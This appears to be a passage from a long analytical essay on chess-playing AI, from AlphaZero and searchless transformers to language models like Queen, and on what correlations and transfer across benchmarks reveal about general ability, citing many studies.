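George claimed in 2020 that a single graphics card could train a system equal to Deep Blue in minutes. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because Deep Blue had no comparable training run. A more generous reading is that a small network could quickly learn to score positions as well as Deep Blue did, and a search program could then use those scores.

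That may be true if a strong program has already scored the training positions, but scoring them takes time too. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues had Stockfish score 15.3 billion moves, which would have taken 8,864 days without parallel processing. A small network would need only a fraction of that data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned without another program's scores in 2017, but its training took about nine hours on more than 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips.

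George was closer to the truth about size. The smallest of the three main transformers that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 9 million parameters, 0.6% as many as GPT-2. It reached a rating of 2054 against other programs on Lichess, a chess website, while GPT-2 lost to an occasional player. Still, 9 million is 60 times the 150,000 parameters George had in mind. The small transformer also learned from Stockfish's scores, whereas GPT-2 had only lists of moves people had played.

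### AlphaZero, and chess without search

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. It learned by repeating a cycle:

1. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses these outputs to decide which lines to explore, and usually arrives at a better choice of move than the network's own.
3. The program plays a game against itself using the search.
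4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.

AlphaZero played 44 million games in this way and became stronger than the best programs with hand-written scoring. The same procedure learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a separate network for each game. This was better evidence for the method hypothesis than Deep Blue had been, since nobody had to supply knowledge of each game's strategy. But unlike most tasks outside games, all three have exact rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the program could practise millions of times at no risk.

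Ruoss and colleagues asked how well a transformer could play without looking ahead at all. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which they converted into a percentage:

chance of winning = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

A one-pawn advantage gives a 59% chance of winning, and a three-pawn advantage gives 75%. The transformer learned to predict this percentage from a position and a proposed move. To play, the program runs the transformer on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted percentage.

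The researchers then held a tournament between versions of several programs. For AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, they compared the full program with one that used only the network's estimates of who would win:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest transformer (270 million parameters) | 2299 | not tested |
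| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | not tested | 2711 |

Search added between 440 and 480 Elo points to the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela. The transformer was weaker than Stockfish, the engine it was trained to imitate, but it outperformed AlphaZero's network playing without search. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero with search.

The transformer could not have done this by memorising answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. The overlap was 14.7% for positions from ordinary games, mostly because many games begin the same way. The transformer had therefore learned something that works in new positions. Size also helped, since the smaller versions, with 9 million and 136 million parameters, were weaker.

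These positions were new, but they came from the same website as the training games, and the rules and the goal were the same. The program could also consult Stockfish when its top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. Without that help, it did not always finish off a won game, because it rated many moves as equally good.

The transformer's rating also depended heavily on its opponents. It reached 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games that programs would play on, the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

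This is good evidence that a transformer can learn much of what a search program works out and apply it to new cases in a single pass. We learn little from it about whether a transformer could have become so strong without a search program to learn from.

### Language models that play from text

A language model can learn chess without anyone deliberately teaching it, because its training text includes records of games. In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for general writing tasks, and people soon noticed that it could play chess. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to Lichess, gave it the record of the game so far and asked for the next move. It beat him, and it played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one. Ruoss and colleagues later measured its rating at 1755 in games against other programs.

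Like GPT-2, the model was continuing a game record rather than playing to win. Carlini began one game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model brought out its own king in reply, as people often do when they play the Bongcloud for fun.

He then gave the model the same puzzle positions, but reached through legal, absurd moves. It solved only about half as many. The model may have taken the odd moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves, or it may have lost track of where the pieces were. An ordinary chess program would have been unaffected, since it gets the position directly.

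Later, more capable models did not play better at first. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 of them. In the first stage, each model played 30 games as Black against a program that chose legal moves at random. The model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves, and it lost if it repeatedly failed to reply in the required format.

Only models trained to reason at length before answering scored above 50%. Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, while other models won 0.7%. Among the non-reasoning models, 72% of games ended because the model failed to follow the instructions, which is a different weakness from playing chess badly.

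The best models then played Dragon, a chess program with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of 758 on a scale based on the website chess.com, slightly above the average player there.

A small change in the set-up could matter as much as a better model. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73% against the random player in the standard version. It scored 97% when the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move.

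Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, got similar results from 13 models in more than 800 games. None of the models beat Maia-1100, a network trained to predict amateurs' moves. Maia-1100 is rated about 1600 on Lichess, which Liu and colleagues describe as roughly the human average. Some models even lost to random play, mainly because they did not produce legal moves in the right format. The best reasoning models, including o3, were almost perfect at identifying a piece and listing its legal moves, so ignorance of the rules does not explain their losses to Maia.

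Wen and colleagues tested chess knowledge more broadly, with 3,500 questions that ranged from finding legal moves to choosing the best comment on a position. They found persistent weaknesses in all five categories.

The ratings of 1755 in 2023 and 758 in 2025 come from different opponents and different tasks, so they don't show that language models became worse at chess. The first rating comes from games against programs on Lichess, and the second from games against Dragon on chess.com's scale. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continued a game record in a format used for millions of games online, while o3 received each position without its history and had to call a set of tools. A model may have a good deal of chess knowledge that it can use in one format but not in another.

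### Ratings in 2026

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, launched Game Arena in 2025 so that language models could play one another. The models received the game as text and had no chess program to help them. According to the chess news site Chessdom, o3 won the opening exhibition among eight models. The official ranking comes from a much larger set of games, over a hundred for every pair of models according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

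Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings among the language models compared. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says that their written reasoning refers to ideas such as king safety and pawn structure, and that they rely on pattern recognition much as people do. But written reasoning is only indirect evidence of how a model chooses its moves, and ranking language models against one another doesn't show how well any of them plays by human standards.

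Bhaskar and colleagues' paper, from October 2026, does allow that comparison. Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight chess programs, and the researchers tied the results to the Lichess scale:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Median FIDE Master (a title two levels lower) | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

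Queen is the researchers' own system. The Gemini and GPT models are general language models, and they used high reasoning settings.

With only 32 games, the margin of error here is about 170 points in either direction, by the formula that Kolasani and colleagues use for their own ratings. The 130-point gap between Gemini and Sol could therefore be due to chance, but Queen's lead over both is too large to be explained that way. Ratings also depend on the scale used. A separate leaderboard cited in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) also put Gemini 3.1 Pro first in April 2026, but with a rating of 1869.

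Even with these reservations, general models have improved a lot since the 2025 tests. A Lichess rating of around 2100 or 2200 is that of a strong amateur. Alexander thought in 2020 that GPT-2's chess might imply more if someone got it to play well, and language models now play well without a chess program attached.

Stockfish is still a match for the language models when it examines only 100 positions per move, which gives it a rating of 2085 and takes an ordinary computer a tiny fraction of a second. A single game by GPT-5.6 Sol often cost Bhaskar and colleagues more than $15. Hofstadter's guess has turned out almost backwards, since the programs that can beat everyone at chess, including the language models that can talk about poetry, do nothing else.

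### Queen and its borrowed engine

Queen outplayed much larger language models because it contains the neural network from the chess program Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues joined this network, which has 240 million parameters, to SmolLM3, a small general language model with about 3 billion. Leela's network processes the position, and connecting layers pass the network's internal numbers to the language model, which writes a move and an explanation. Queen does not search ahead when it plays.

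Training had three stages. The connecting layers first learned to answer questions about a position, such as which pieces stand on a given line or where a bishop could move. Next, the language model learned to write explanations by training on about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After this stage, its rating was 1782.

The last stage was seven rounds of practice. In each round, Queen suggested three moves for a position and explained the positions that followed. A second language model combined these explanations into one for the original position, and the researchers trained Queen's next version on the result. Stockfish filtered out bad moves and sometimes supplied a better one. Queen's rating rose to 2697.

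Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the paper rates Leela's network alone at 2987, which is 290 points above Queen. It concludes that Queen's skill comes from the engine and that the researchers' achievement was to put the engine's judgement into words.

That is broadly right, but the rating of 514 in its headline comes from a test of an earlier version, rated 1782, before the seven rounds of practice. Bhaskar and colleagues removed Leela's network and instead gave the language model a written list of the pieces and their squares. It lost all 32 games, and their method assigns a rating of 514 to a player who loses every game. The language model's real strength could be lower, and nobody has measured how the finished Queen would play without Leela.

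Another test in the paper shows that the model could not use Leela's chess knowledge without the first stage of training. When the researchers kept Leela's network but skipped that stage, the model again lost all 32 games. Queen also does not simply repeat Leela's choices. In positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, it chose a different move from Leela's 54% of the time.

Queen's success is therefore evidence that a language model can learn to use a specialist network. This ability could be valuable in other fields, and the researchers suggest robotics and computer use, but they have tested only chess. The result is weak evidence about general intelligence, because Queen would need a new specialist, and training in how to use it, for each new field.

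Queen's explanations were also weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations for sound use of chess ideas and gave Queen 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for its own. A model is unlikely to be an impartial judge of its own work, but the researchers acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes patterns that are not on the board.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A high rating can come from remembering how similar positions were played, from working out what to do, or from both. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tried to separate the two with three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained positions that occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second, they played ten random moves for each side from the starting position and kept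 only positions absent from the database. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

They asked each model for the best move and measured how many centipawns its choice lost compared with Stockfish's. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. Two of the newest models they tested gave these results on their lowest reasoning settings:

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss |
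|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.2% | 14 | 2.2% | 35 |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 207 | 17.0% | 434 |
| Random placement | 51.6% | 729 | 72.0% | 830 |

The illegal moves are more telling because the rules are the same in every position. A system that had fully grasped them should make about as few illegal moves in one set of positions as in another. Notation errors affected 14% of Claude's answers and may account for much of its increase in illegal moves. Gemini made such errors in fewer than 1% of its answers, yet it still made illegal moves in more than half of the random positions.

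The average losses are harder to interpret because some positions are more difficult than others. Even Leela, which made no illegal moves, lost between 4 and 54 centipawns on average, depending on the set of positions. Pleiss and colleagues also did not test people on the random positions.

On the randomly placed pieces, raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to moderate reduced its average loss from about 850 centipawns to 299. The percentage improvement was larger on well-known positions, and GPT-5 used about five times as much text to reason about the random ones. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning mainly helps models use what they remember. But the improvement in centipawns was largest on the random positions, where memory is least useful. A model that could only recall earlier games could not have improved so much on them.

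Small networks trained on chess can depend far more on familiar material. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a 25-million-parameter model on 13.3 million puzzle positions with their best moves. On 300 new puzzles that required checkmate in one, two or three moves, the model found a correct move in 81.7% of positions. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on chess games, puzzles and websites, did so in 27.9%.

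Tang also trained a copy of the small model on positions from games between versions of Stockfish. It got only 2.2% of the puzzle moves right, and most of the moves it suggested were illegal. It had trained on only about 55,000 positions, so a shortage of data may explain much of its failure. The comparison still shows that a high puzzle score can come from training on many similar puzzles.

Such a score may not even predict how well a model plays chess. C1-4B, another language model trained on puzzles, found the right first move in 48% of a varied set of puzzles, according to results Tang cites. But it lost all 32 full games that Bhaskar and colleagues had it play.

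Changing the rules would be a stricter test than rearranging the pieces. If bishops moved like knights, someone who knows chess could start playing immediately, though not well. AlphaZero's network would need retraining, and Deep Blue's engineers would have had to redesign its chips, which had the pieces' moves built in. A general language model could at least be given the new rule in a sentence, and how often it then made legal moves would show how far its knowledge of chess extends beyond the games in its training data.

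### How much of the skill came in passing

A general language model's chess ability bears on the system hypothesis in a way that AlphaZero's does not, because the same trained model can also write programs and answer questions about law. The strength of this evidence depends on how the model learned to play. If its developers did not set out to teach it chess, its ability suggests that broad training produces competence at tasks nobody had in mind. But if they trained it on millions of games or rewarded it for winning, its ability shows roughly what Ruoss and colleagues had already shown, that a transformer can learn chess from enough chess data.

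Outsiders can't easily tell whether a language model picked up chess in passing or was deliberately trained on it, since AI companies seldom publish their training data. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct seems to have picked it up in passing, because its play surprised people and depended so much on the format of game records. That is harder to assume of later models. Google treats chess as a measure of reasoning and has promoted its own models' position on the Game Arena ranking, so it has a reason to train them on the game.

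A model's chess rating is much weaker evidence of general competence when it is unclear whether the model had dedicated chess training. Suppose that a model without such training would reach 2200 with probability 0.5 if broad training produces general competence, and with probability 0.1 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the result would raise the estimated probability that broad training produces general competence from 10% to 36%. Suppose also that a model with dedicated training would reach 2200 with probability 0.9 in both cases, which would leave the estimate at 10%. Someone who thinks dedicated training is 50% likely has to average these figures, which gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. The ratio falls to 1.4, and the estimate rises only to about 13%.

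## Whether skill on one task goes with, or carries over to, skill on others

Even if a language model learned chess without being trained specifically for it, its play is evidence only that it can play chess. To conclude anything about its other abilities, we need a link between chess and those abilities. The link could be a correlation, meaning that those who do better at one task tend to do better at another. Or it could be transfer, meaning that training on one task improves performance on another. A correlation can exist without transfer. For example, children with bigger feet tend to read better because foot size and reading ability both increase with age.

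### Chess skill and intelligence in people

Better chess players tend to score somewhat higher on tests of cognitive ability. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive ability, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was about the same for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, processing speed and acquired knowledge.

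A correlation of 0.24 is weak. It means that one quantity accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in the other. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so we should expect a player who is one standard deviation better at chess than another to have an IQ only about 3.6 points higher.

The link was weaker still among stronger players. The correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning was 0.32 in unranked players and 0.14 in ranked ones, and 0.32 in young people and 0.11 in adults. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that practice builds specialised mechanisms that gradually take over from general ability. But ranked players all play well, and a correlation shrinks when a sample covers only a narrow range of skill, so these figures may understate the link in the whole population. A high chess rating is therefore only modest evidence of general intelligence,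 even in a person.

### How factor analysis works

Many tests produce too many correlations to read one by one, so researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that would account for all of them. Psychologists developed the method to study people's test scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests, and describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive.

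Take four imaginary models and three tests, scored out of 100:

| Model | Mathematics | History | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 |

Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, and history and programming have a correlation of 0.6. One explanation is that a single general ability affects all three scores. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes this hypothesis as an equation:

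score on a test = loading × general ability + remainder

A test's loading measures how strongly its score depends on the general ability. The remainder covers luck and anything specific to that test.

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted average of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation in scores. When the correlations are all similar, the best weights are nearly equal, and the share of the variation that this average captures is roughly:

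share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

Here *k* is the number of tests and *r* is the average correlation between them. In the example, *k* is 3 and *r* is 0.73, so the share is (1 + 2 × 0.73)/3, or 82%.

By the same formula, the common factor looks stronger when there are fewer tests. If the average correlation is 0.5, the first component captures 67% of the variation in three tests but only 52% in thirty. Even if three tests were uncorrelated, the first component would still capture 33%.

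### What language models' scores have in common

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 models on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together captured about 97%.

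Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public collection and removed near-copies until 591 were left. The models' scores on 12 tests were all positively correlated with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40–50% in people.

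Three studies got similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used ten current benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used the few models with complete results on five well-known benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used thousands of open models and 19 kinds of puzzle from one benchmark.

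| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | at least 73% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70% for another set of results. Studies disagree more about the remainder. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an early analysis that found three factors with another that found only one.

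These shares are higher than in people, but that doesn't make language models more general than people. Ilić and Gignac didn't test spatial ability, which broad tests for people include, and similar tests correlate more. Many of their tests also had hundreds of questions, so chance affected the scores less, which raises correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

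Epoch AI, a research group, has turned the common factor into a running score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chose the values that best fitted 1,324 published scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

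GPT-4's capability was estimated at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. The formula therefore makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

Equal steps on such an index need not be equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point by comparing the index to IQ, where the statistical model determines the spacing between scores. Ho and colleagues also accept that one number can't fully describe a model. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

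Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns in benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured only about half the variation, no doubt partly because the benchmarks were more numerous and varied than in most of the other studies. Models scored high on a much smaller second component if they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

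### Why the scores rise together

A common factor is a pattern in scores that several mechanisms can produce. Krakauer cites an old objection from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson that the correlations in people could come from overlap between tests. Suppose people have no general ability, only 100 unrelated ones, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. That is about what psychologists find in real people.

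Scale is the most obvious common cause in language models. Within each family of models, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, with the largest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Scale may make scores on different tasks rise together, as age does with children's foot size and reading ability.

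Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the common factor. This adjustment does not remove the effects of better data and longer training.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for size. When Kearns added size to the statistical model and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, two factors of similar importance replaced the one dominant factor, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But using the S-shaped curve without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The change of curve therefore seems to have split the factor, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim about size.

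Differences in release date have a similar effect. Suppose one old model scores 20 in mathematics and 30 in history, and another scores 30 and 20. Of two new models, one scores 70 in mathematics and 80 in history, and the other scores 80 and 70. In each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at history. Across all four models, however, the correlation between mathematics and history scores is 0.92, because the new models are better at both subjects.

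Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, based on how they rank models, but warns that a set of models ranging from GPT-2 to those of 2025 will produce high correlations almost automatically. Krakauer adds that companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet and tune them with the same well-known benchmarks in mind.

Looking at one period at a time should reduce the effect of release dates. When Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer attributes the fall to models that specialise in reasoning. But the later group contained only four models, and the newest models score close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks. Differences between near-maximum scores are largely chance,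 which lowers correlations whether or not models are specialising.

It matters which common cause is at work, but benchmark scores would look about the same under either of the two that Epoch AI describes. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all.

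If a larger network trained on more text gets better at law, algebra and programming without separate work on each, then one method is producing many skills, as the method hypothesis predicts, and scale should not be treated only as a confounder to remove from the data. But the scores reflect the company's spending if they rise together because it hired lawyers, mathematicians and programmers to write training problems. Epoch AI regards Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

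### A correlation belongs to the group that produced it

A correlation among language models is no evidence about a different kind of system. Suppose four language models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20, 30 and 40 in chess. The correlation is 1. Adding a chess engine that scores 100 in chess and 0 in mathematics changes it to −0.45. Using the first correlation to predict the engine's mathematics score would give a badly wrong answer, and so would using correlations among people to infer Deep Blue's other abilities from its chess.

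Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many language models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) points out that no single scale can rank both people and models correctly on both tests. On the hardest part of GPQA, a skilled non-specialist scored 22%, slightly below chance, and the best model scored 95%.

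The essay therefore fits four abilities instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. By August 2026, the best AI models were above every group of people on science, including committees of experts, but below the experts on fluid intelligence. How they compared with the average person on fluid intelligence is less clear, because six of the ten runs of the statistical model placed them above and four below. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the statistical model produced stable axes only after its makers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything.

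Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch with tests that psychologists designed for people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out the missing pattern. People average 81% on the picture version, but a small group scored about 44% on a version made of letters and symbols. Language models did better with the letters and symbols.

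Across the ten models studied, scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. A combined score on Raven's matrices and tests of spatial working memory and adapting to changed rules had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average. The common factor therefore extends to some tests outside the usual benchmarks, but not necessarily to all of them.

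### Chess and music lessons

Whether skill transfers from one task to another is an old question in education. In the studies Burgoyne and colleagues collected, chess players had an average IQ of about 120, compared with a population average of 100. This could be because chess lessons make children cleverer, as some people have concluded, or because clever people may be more likely to take up chess. Only an experiment can separate the two explanations.

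In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, who also worked on that study, reviewed experiments on chess and music lessons for children. On average, the lessons produced small to moderate gains on cognitive and school tests. The gains were smaller in better-designed experiments, particularly those with an active control group, whose children spent the same time on a different new activity. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer, where training improves skills that have little in common with it, is rare.

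The apparent benefit of learning chess depends on what the control group does. Suppose a class that learns chess gains 8 points on a mathematics test, a class with ordinary lessons gains 3, and a class that learns draughts gains 7. Chess seems to add 5 points compared with ordinary lessons, but only 1 compared with draughts. The other 4 points would come from things the two games share, such as novelty, extra attention from a teacher, or practice at concentrating.

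### Training language models on games

Experiments on language models can be cleaner because researchers can copy a model and train each copy differently. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards. The same model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce text that led to wins and less likely to produce text that led to losses.

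Some positions are easier to win from than others, so the program compared each result with the average for that side:

learning signal = result − average result for that side of that game

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If the player who moves first averages 0.4, subtracting that average gives a signal of 0.6 for a win and −1.4 for a loss. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 rounds of training.

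The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They also trained copies to imitate games played by a larger model, 25,000 in all. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average scores were:

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating games of Kuhn poker | 37.4% |
| Imitating all three games | 39.7% |
| Playing itself at Kuhn poker | 43.4% |
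| Playing itself at all three games | 44.5% |

A gain of more than ten percentage points is large, and none of the training problems came from the benchmarks. Training on Kuhn poker alone produced most of the gain. Kuhn poker has only three cards and very little strategy to learn, so the model probably did not carry over skill at poker itself. Liu and colleagues found examples of three habits in both the games and the mathematics: working through cases one by one, calculating expected values, and spotting patterns.

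Another explanation is that the training drew out abilities the model already had. The 4-billion-parameter model had learned to continue text but not yet to answer questions, so almost any practice at writing out its reasoning and then giving an answer might have raised its scores. A Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only 2 points, which fits this explanation well. But a model that had already been trained on reasoning problems still improved, which suggests that the games added something.

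The control groups don't isolate what the games contribute. The copy with no further training is like the class with ordinary lessons. The imitating copies are closer to an active control, but they learned by a different method as well as from different games. Copies trained by reinforcement learning on the same games but against fixed opponents also did worse than those that played against themselves, so the benefit did not come from just any practice at these games. A better control would be another copy given the same amount of reinforcement learning on a written task with the same format and no strategy in it.

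*Play to Generalize* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that process images. After reinforcement learning on visual games, the models did better on questions about mathematics and other subjects. The gains depended critically on the design of the prompts and rewards, so here too the choice of game was only part of the explanation.

Transfer between two games is a more modest claim. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), an agent trained on Minesweeper then improved at Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole, even though its network's weights no longer changed. An agent trained on Frozen Lake did the same at Minesweeper. The paper presents this as a general skill of reasoning and planning. But a language model might learn a simple new game anyway, so only the improvement beyond what the same model achieves without training on the first game counts as transfer.

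### Training on mathematics

AI companies train their models heavily on mathematics, because a computer can check the answers, and they hope the models will also improve at other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 open models with strong results in mathematics and compared their gains there with their gains in other kinds of reasoning, such as programming and planning, and in tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Some models had improved on the other tasks and others had not.

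Finished models differ in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so the researchers also trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained with reinforcement learning improved in other subjects too, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. Both groups studied mathematics, so the subject can't explain the difference.

This fits the result from the three small games, where playing helped more than imitating. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning the model can already produce, whereas imitation trains it to reproduce somebody else's text and can overwrite what it had learned. If so, the transfer depends heavily on the model's earlier broad training. A network trained only on chess positions has learned no algebra to which it could apply better reasoning habits.

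### Correlation without transfer

In people, chess skill is correlated with intelligence, but chess lessons seem to do little to raise intelligence. In language models, scores on different tasks are strongly correlated, and training on one task sometimes improves performance on others. That improvement doesn't necessarily explain the correlation. Developers train the same model on mathematics, programming, law and much else, so its scores would rise together even if no skill helped any other.

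Epoch AI notes that developers are spending heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which they would have little reason to do if every improvement carried over to other tasks by itself. But that material might also produce wide transfer. Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. It is hard for outsiders to tell which benchmarks are unusual, because they don't know what the models trained on. People also tend to notice new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would bias the test towards finding no connection.

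A correlation between tasks can also easily stop holding when a developer trains a model specifically for one of them. Suppose that among models with no special chess training, chess scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the average of other benchmarks. A model that is one standard deviation above average at chess should then be about 0.7 standard deviations above average on the other benchmarks. If its developer adds millions of chess games to its training and raises its chess score by two more standard deviations, the same calculation gives a further gain of 1.4 standard deviations on the other benchmarks, but the actual gain is zero if the chess training doesn't transfer.

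## What the choice of benchmark does to the conclusion

Studies of correlation and transfer treat a score on a mathematics benchmark as a measure of mathematical ability. Whether they are right depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. A driving test held only in an empty car park would have low construct validity, because people could pass it without being able to cope with traffic. Their results could be consistent from week to week and still be a poor guide to who is safe on a motorway.

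### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark can stand for general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. In their view, a benchmark of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" fails for a similar reason, since any dataset is finite and particular people put it together from the material they had.

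One example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs whose creators hoped to map the entire world of objects. They took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words made for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

GLUE is a set of language tasks intended to measure general language understanding. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They rejected some because of licensing problems or awkward formats, and others because existing systems already did too well on them. Every task they kept involved a single sentence or a pair of sentences. In January 2021, Microsoft nonetheless described its model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

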